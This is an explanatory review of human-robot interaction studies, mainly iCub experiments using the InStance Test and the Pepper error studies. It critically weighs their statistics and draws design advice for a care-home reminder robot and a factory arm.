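A study of decision speed did find a shift in InStance scores. In *Don’t overthink*, Marchesi, Perez-Osorio and colleagues (2020) gave participants the test before and after they watched a robot that was either mostly decisive or mostly hesitant. Decisive behaviour with rare, unexpected hesitations led to more mental explanations than mainly hesitant behaviour did.

The comparison provides little evidence about variability, although the paper's subtitle attributes the effect to "fast decision making combined with behavior variability". According to the team's project page, *Do expectations about intelligent robots influence the type of descriptions people use*, one group saw 80 per cent decisive and 20 per cent hesitant behaviour, and the other saw the opposite proportions. (The page mixes up its group labels in one place, but the paper's abstract is clear about the direction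 of the result.) If decisive and hesitant actions count as two values, an 80/20 mixture has the same variance whichever of them is more common. The difference between the groups could come from the robot's speed, or from hesitation seeming more meaningful when it is rare. To separate variability from speed, the researchers would have needed a robot that was always decisive.

In both groups, people who expected more of robots also gave more mental explanations. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some of the variation in scores comes from the participants rather than the robot's behaviour.

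### The 2021 pupil study

Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) returned to the solitaire game in *I Am Looking for Your Mind* to study these differences between people. Participants again watched both the replayed human behaviour and the single repeated pattern. After each, they went to another room and took half of the InStance Test while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. They heard the test sentences through headphones so that reading would not disturb the measurement. The researchers recruited 42 people and analysed data from 34.

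The average InStance score was 43.44 out of 100 after the human behaviour and 43.80 after the repeated pattern (p = .934).

The difference is close to zero, but the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The scores had standard deviations of about 18 points, and the published test treats the two sets as if they came from different people. Calculated that way, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower after the human behaviour to about 8 points higher. That range includes a change as large as the rises of almost 6 points in the short and medium groups of the repetition experiment. Comparing each person's two scores directly would probably have given a narrower interval.

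Marchesi and colleagues did find an effect when they analysed choices instead of averages. They counted slider positions above 50 as mental choices and those below 50 as mechanical ones. Their main analysis covers the 21 people whose overall scores were more than half a standard deviation from the mean. Twelve leaned towards mental explanations, with an average of 62, and nine leaned towards mechanical ones, with an average of 28. The 21 chose mental explanations more often after the human behaviour than after the repeated pattern (p < .001).

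This can be true even though the averages hardly differ, because the two analyses include different numbers of people, and moving a slider from 45 to 55 changes a choice but barely changes an average. An effect that appears only after the scores are converted into choices is weaker evidence than one that also appears in the scores themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that the conversion discards information.

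The researchers calculated participants' "leaning" from the same InStance answers that they then analysed, rather than measuring it before participants met the robot. The study therefore can't show how people were inclined to see iCub beforehand. Because the leaning averages over both behaviours, sorting people by it does not in itself favour one behaviour over the other.

Among the nine people who leaned towards mechanical explanations, pupils were wider when the choice matched the behaviour they had just seen (p = .005). Marchesi and colleagues think that these people noticed the robot's behaviour and made an effort to take it into account. The twelve who leaned towards mental explanations tended to have wider pupils for mental choices, whatever the robot had done, but this was not significant (p = .083). The researchers suggest that this group paid less attention to the details. Groups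 of nine and twelve are small for such conclusions, particularly as the difference between the two patterns was significant only when the analysis included the 13 people in the middle.

### What the null results mean for variability

The solitaire experiments are the most direct test of whether variability changes how people explain a robot's behaviour, and they give little evidence that it does so on its own. The contrast was strong, since the researchers had designed the mechanical behaviour to be as different as possible from the human one. Other experiments can't easily isolate the effect of variability. In the group's shared film-watching experiment, for example, Marchesi and colleagues gave the human-like robot emotional reactions and recorded speech, so it differed from the mechanical one in much more than variability.

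A real effect could have gone undetected for several reasons. Marchesi and colleagues suspect that the effect carried over from one session to the next, because everyone saw both behaviours. Comparing only the first behaviour each person saw would avoid this, but would leave only about 17 people per group in the 2021 study. The InStance Test also shows photographs of iCub in unrelated scenes, so an effect would appear only if participants applied what they saw during the solitaire game to the robot in general.

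The two null results may not be independent. The 40 people who only watched in the 2020 experiment included 24 women and had a mean age of 24.1, with a standard deviation of 3.73. The 42 people recruited for the 2021 study also included 24 women, with a mean age of 24.05 and the same standard deviation. Neither paper reports that the samples overlap, but figures this similar make it quite likely.

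The solitaire results also count somewhat against Abubshait and Wykowska's explanation of their gaze experiment. If repetition makes a robot seem mechanical, the single repeated pattern should have produced lower scores than the human movements. However, each solitaire sequence lasted only eight minutes, about as long as the short gaze session, and any sign of a difference in the gaze experiment came after much longer exposure.

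## Choosing behaviour for a robot that should seem more or less intentional

Replaying human movements had little effect on InStance scores. A few minutes with a sociable iCub had a much larger effect, and that experiment is the best starting point for deciding how a robot should behave.

### Watching films with iCub

Marchesi and colleagues ran the film-watching experiment in Italy, published it in 2022 and then repeated it in Singapore. Participants took half of the InStance Test, watched three documentary clips with iCub and then took the other half. They sat about 1.3 metres from the robot, and the clips lasted about four minutes in total.

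For one group, iCub behaved like a friendly companion. It introduced itself, asked the participant's name and invited them to watch some videos. It used cameras in its eyes to find the participant's face and make eye contact. At the climax of each clip it reacted with sadness, awe or happiness, using movements, facial expressions and sounds that an actor had recorded. Afterwards it said goodbye. A hidden experimenter triggered the spoken greetings (a Wizard-of-Oz set-up).

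The other group met an iCub that behaved mechanically. Its cameras were off, so it couldn't make eye contact. It described its calibration in a synthetic voice instead of greeting anyone. During the clips it repeated the same movements of the torso, head and neck, and it beeped where the other version had made emotional sounds.

| Country | iCub's behaviour | InStance score before (0–100) | InStance score after | Change |
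|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Human-like | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
| Italy | Mechanical | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore | Mechanical | 43.89 | 43.01 | −0.88 |

Scores rose by almost 9 points more with the human-like robot than with the mechanical one, averaged over the two countries. The published test of this difference (p < .001) implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 14 points.

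The replication is less convincing on its own. The rise in Singapore was about half the rise in Italy, and the researchers tested significance by pooling the new data with the Italian data they were trying to replicate. If individual changes varied about as much in both countries, Singapore's 6.7-point gap between the two robots has a standard error of roughly 3.4 points, so the gap is close to the usual threshold for significance. Nationality had no significant effect, so the true effect may well be the same in both countries, somewhere between the two estimates.

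The Singapore groups met different robots, but they were also separate samples, with mean ages of 35.5 and 43.5. The researchers excluded 20 of the 72 people who met the human-like robot, because of problems such as joint failures or the robot not recognising a face behind a mask. The results from the remaining 52 therefore show the effect of a sociable robot only when it works properly.

A designer can't tell from these results which part of the friendly behaviour to copy. The greeting, eye contact, emotions, voice, relevance of the reactions and amount of repetition in the movements all changed together. The mechanical robot also talked about its calibration, which was a fairly strong hint that it was a machine, but this can't account for most of the gap, since scores hardly changed in the mechanical groups.

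### Responsiveness and eye contact

In this section, evidence for a design choice is direct if an experiment changed only that feature and measured the effect on how much people explained the robot's behaviour in mental terms. It is bundled if other features changed too, and only suggestive if the experiment measured something else or the result is very uncertain.

The evidence doesn't separate the effect of responsiveness from that of iCub's greeting, voice and emotions. iCub's reactions fitted the films, but the team had programmed them in advance, and the robot responded to the participant only in the greeting, with a person's help. Researchers could keep those features the same and have half the participants see the reactions at the wrong moments. If scores rose just as much for that half, a pleasant manner would be enough to raise them.

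Other work suggests that social behaviour may matter more than realistic movement. *Factors influencing the adoption of the intentional stance*, a book chapter, argues that people are more likely to treat a robot as intentional when an interaction creates a bond with it, whether or not the two share a goal. *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub* (2022) reports an increase in this tendency after people shared a task with the robot. *Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab Binney, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) concludes that socialness influences the attribution of mental states to robots more than human-likeness does. The contrast between the solitaire and film experiments is consistent with this, but the experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

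People followed iCub's gaze slightly more after it had looked them in the eye, which is direct evidence that eye contact affects attention. Marchesi and colleagues add that this difference did not appear in studies that showed the robot's face only on a screen. The evidence that eye contact makes people more likely to explain the robot's behaviour in mental terms comes from the film experiment, which did not test eye contact separately from everything else.

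Eye contact is more clearly useful when a robot needs to ask for something, as it was for the on-screen character in Hechler and colleagues' block-giving task. A designer may only need the request to be clear, no matter how people explain the rest of the robot's behaviour.

### Timing and session length

Given the null results of the solitaire experiments, there is little reason to add random delays to make a robot seem intentional. Variable timing may still help if the aim is to make people think a person is controlling the robot.

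A robot also has delays that nobody chose. Marchesi and colleagues recommend repeatedly measuring how long the robot takes to complete an action after a command is sent, such as pressing a button or reaching a gaze direction, to find the average, spread and extremes. Their advice is for experimenters, but it applies to designers too. In the Singapore gaze experiment, the researchers excluded nine of 44 people because technical problems, including head movements that started outside the permitted window, left too few valid trials. Designers have to check that timing they intend to be fixed really is, and they should know how the motors already affect timing when they want it to be human-like.

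The evidence on session length is only suggestive. In the 2020 gaze experiment, scores rose less after the longest exposure, but each group had about nine people. Phillips and de Visser (2026) give a reason to expect some decline in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. They suggest that people may attribute more to a robot while it is new to them and less as they learn how it works, though they expect this to vary from person to person.

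Long contact does not necessarily make people lose interest, though. Marchesi and colleagues cite work by Laban and others in which caregivers talked to a social robot for longer and in more detail after five weeks. A conversation gives people something new to respond to, unlike a repeated head turn. These studies measured engagement, not mental explanations, and the film experiment measured scores immediately after a single short session. We don't know how long its effect lasts, which is a problem for anyone designing a robot for daily use.

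### What to tell users

Hechler and colleagues say in their abstract that when gaze was ambiguous, participants were more likely to see communicative intent if they believed a human controlled the character. The published percentages barely support this claim.

| Character's gaze | Block given, "human" gaze (%) | Block given, "AI" gaze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact, same block twice | 97.25 | 98.28 |
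| Eye contact, different blocks | 77.31 | 76.60 |
| No eye contact, same block twice | 61.44 | 59.92 |
| No eye contact, different blocks | 39.52 | 41.18 |

The two middle rows are the ambiguous cases, where one cue suggests a request and the other is missing. Belief in human gaze raised giving by 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points in those rows, and lowered it by 1.0 and 1.7 points in the other two. This change in direction produced a significant interaction (p = .003), but none of the four differences was significant on its own, and neither was the overall effect of belief (p = .300). The interaction disappeared when the researchers analysed the first and second halves of the session separately, although each analysis had less data.

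The abstract lists 160 participants, but the researchers recruited 170, including replacements for people who doubted what they had been told, and analysed 125. The result therefore comes from people who mostly believed the story about where the gaze came from, and that story still barely affected their choices.

It did affect their expectations. Beforehand, participants expected the "human" character to communicate better and to be easier and more enjoyable to deal with. Their ratings after each half showed no such difference. When they compared the two characters directly at the end, they slightly preferred the "human" one for communication, pleasantness and naturalness, although both had behaved identically. The averages were between 3.16 and 3.42 on a scale where 3 meant no preference.

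Hechler and colleagues suggest that people may now take the intentional stance towards AI systems too, so the label matters less than it did in older experiments such as the 2012 gaze study. That's possible, but they also told participants that the character sometimes needed help, which may have left little room for the label to matter. In either case, hinting that a person controls a robot that runs on a program would be deceptive, and the best recent evidence shows almost no benefit from doing so. That evidence comes from how people interpret an on-screen character's gaze, so it is only suggestive about how they explain a robot's behaviour.

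### When a robot should seem less intentional

In Science Focus' *Robots need to act more human-like to help us bond with them*, a report on the film experiment, Wykowska says that social bonding with robots "might be beneficial in some contexts", but she has never argued that every robot should seem as intentional as possible. She gives the example of older people in care, who might be more willing to follow recommendations about their medication if they had bonded with the robot. She says the next step for research is to find out in which contexts bonding benefits people's well-being. In the World Economic Forum's *How a robot's gaze can affect the human brain* (2021), she makes the same point about "social attunement" and adds that in some contexts it "should not occur".

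How human-like a robot's behaviour should be seems to depend on whether the worker has to coordinate with the robot as a partner or concentrate on something else. Wells reports Wykowska's view that human-like behaviour may help robots that work alongside people, but that a robot used only as a tool in an operating room is safer when it is predictable. *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions*, the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia's announcement of her group's 2021 gaze study, names factories and air traffic control as places where social signals might distract people. The type of workplace doesn't settle the choice, because a factory could contain both kinds of robot.

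The 2021 study gives some evidence that a robot's gaze can distract people. Forty participants played iCub at chicken, a game in which two simulated cars drive towards each other and each player decides whether to swerve. Participants decided more slowly when iCub looked at them than when it looked away, although its gaze was irrelevant to the game. Wykowska compares this to playing poker against a robot that stares while its opponent chooses a move.

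According to the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia, the delay may have come from thinking harder about what iCub would do, or from the effort of ignoring its eyes. Only the first explanation has much to do with seeing the robot as intentional. The experiment changed where iCub looked, not how people explained its behaviour, so it shows that eye contact at the wrong moment slows people's decisions. A designer could avoid this delay by having the robot look away while someone is deciding, without making the rest of its behaviour mechanical.

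People may also feel less in control. In a separate 2020 experiment, Ciardo and colleagues reported that attributing intentional agency to a robot reduces people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their outcomes. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) tested whether people also feel agency over a robot's actions. Participants reported when their own actions and iCub's had occurred, which is an indirect measure of agency. They showed some sense of agency over iCub's actions, and it was stronger in those who had attributed more intentionality to robots beforehand.

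A feeling of shared control could be welcome in a joint task, but less so where one person has to stay alert and take responsibility for stopping the machine. Neither finding establishes whether workers intervene later or less often, which a safety engineer would want to know.

The most detailed evidence on errors comes from Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. They had 50 men talk to Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, and spoke the same words without moving to the rest. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, participants in one task imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper then argued for one they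 hadn't chosen. In another, they ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. Pepper made no errors in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically and asked people to repeat themselves.

Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on people's decisions fell by more than half. Accounts differ somewhat on how much worse this was for the expressive version. Krueger told Drexel University that errors hurt a charming robot more than a plain one. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not Pepper was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains processed the errors.

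The second description is probably safer for a designer to use. Self-reported trust fell sharply for both versions. With the expressive Pepper, the errors also came with more activity in brain regions involved in social reasoning, and participants with more oxytocin in their saliva trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Oxytocin is better known as a bonding hormone, but the researchers interpret it here as a sign of vigilance. The full chain from brain activity to oxytocin to trust to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses of about 25 men per version. In the main sequence, the errors always came last, after participants had spent a long time with the robot, though further analyses with a counterbalanced order gave slight support for the same pattern.

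These results are good evidence for making a robot reliable, and weaker evidence that errors do more damage when it is expressive. They include no measure of the intentional stance. One of the researchers told George Mason University that trust in human-robot teams "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized". That advice is sensible whichever version loses more trust.

Making a robot seem *less* intentional than people already assume may be harder than keeping it from seeming more so. The mechanical iCub barely changed InStance scores, even though it beeped, avoided eye contact and talked about calibrating its joints. Average scores didn't fall in any group in the 2020 gaze experiment either. Phillips and de Visser think people attribute human qualities to machines by default, and that designers probably can't eliminate this habit. In their example, a robot with eyes moves away when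 someone approaches, and one person may think it is frightened while another thinks it is being polite. Removing the face might reduce perceived intentionality more than changing the movement would, but the iCub experiments didn't test this, because every participant saw the same humanoid body.

### A medication-reminder robot and a factory arm

Suppose one team is building a humanoid robot to remind care home residents to take their tablets, and another is building an arm that passes parts to an assembly line worker. The first team wants its robot to seem somewhat intentional because Wykowska suggests that bonding may help people follow advice. The second team wants the worker to treat the arm as a tool.

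| Choice | Reminder robot | Factory arm | Support from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Greets the resident by name and reacts when they take the tablet | Moves only when the task requires it, with no greeting or emotional sounds | Bundled: the film experiment changed all of this together |
| Eye contact | Looks at the resident to give the reminder, then looks away while they sort their tablets | No eyes or face | Direct for slower decisions in a game, bundled for mental explanations |
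| Timing | Reminds at the agreed time, without artificial hesitation | Same path and speed every time | No reliable gain in mental explanations from varied movement |
| Session length | Short visits with some change in the conversation | Repetition for the whole shift | Suggestive only |
| What users are told | That a program runs it, and when a person can take over | That a program runs it, and where it will move | Almost no benefit from claiming human control, in an on-screen task |

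The reminder robot's social settings have the better support, because an experiment with a comparison group found a rise in mental explanations. However, the film experiment did not measure compliance, so it does not show whether that rise would make residents more likely to take their tablets. Its Singapore participants were also mostly much younger than care-home residents. To test the effect on tablet-taking, the team would have to compare a friendly and a plain version of the robot over several weeks, counting the doses taken and giving the InStance Test. It should also ask residents whether they understand what the robot can do, since Phillips and de Visser list false expectations and one-sided attachment among the concerns about human-like robots.

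Fixed movement is a reasonable choice for the arm, mainly because the worker needs to know where it will go. The data don't show that repetition will make the arm seem less intentional. It's fine if workers start saying that the arm "wants" the next part, as long as they still predict its path correctly and know that they have to press the stop button themselves.

Both teams should work on reliability before manner, especially for the reminder robot. Pepper lost its influence partly because it interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves, and a robot with imperfect speech recognition is likely to make the same errors with a resident who speaks quietly. After one failed attempt, the reminder robot would do better to show the reminder on a screen and call a carer than to continue the conversation.
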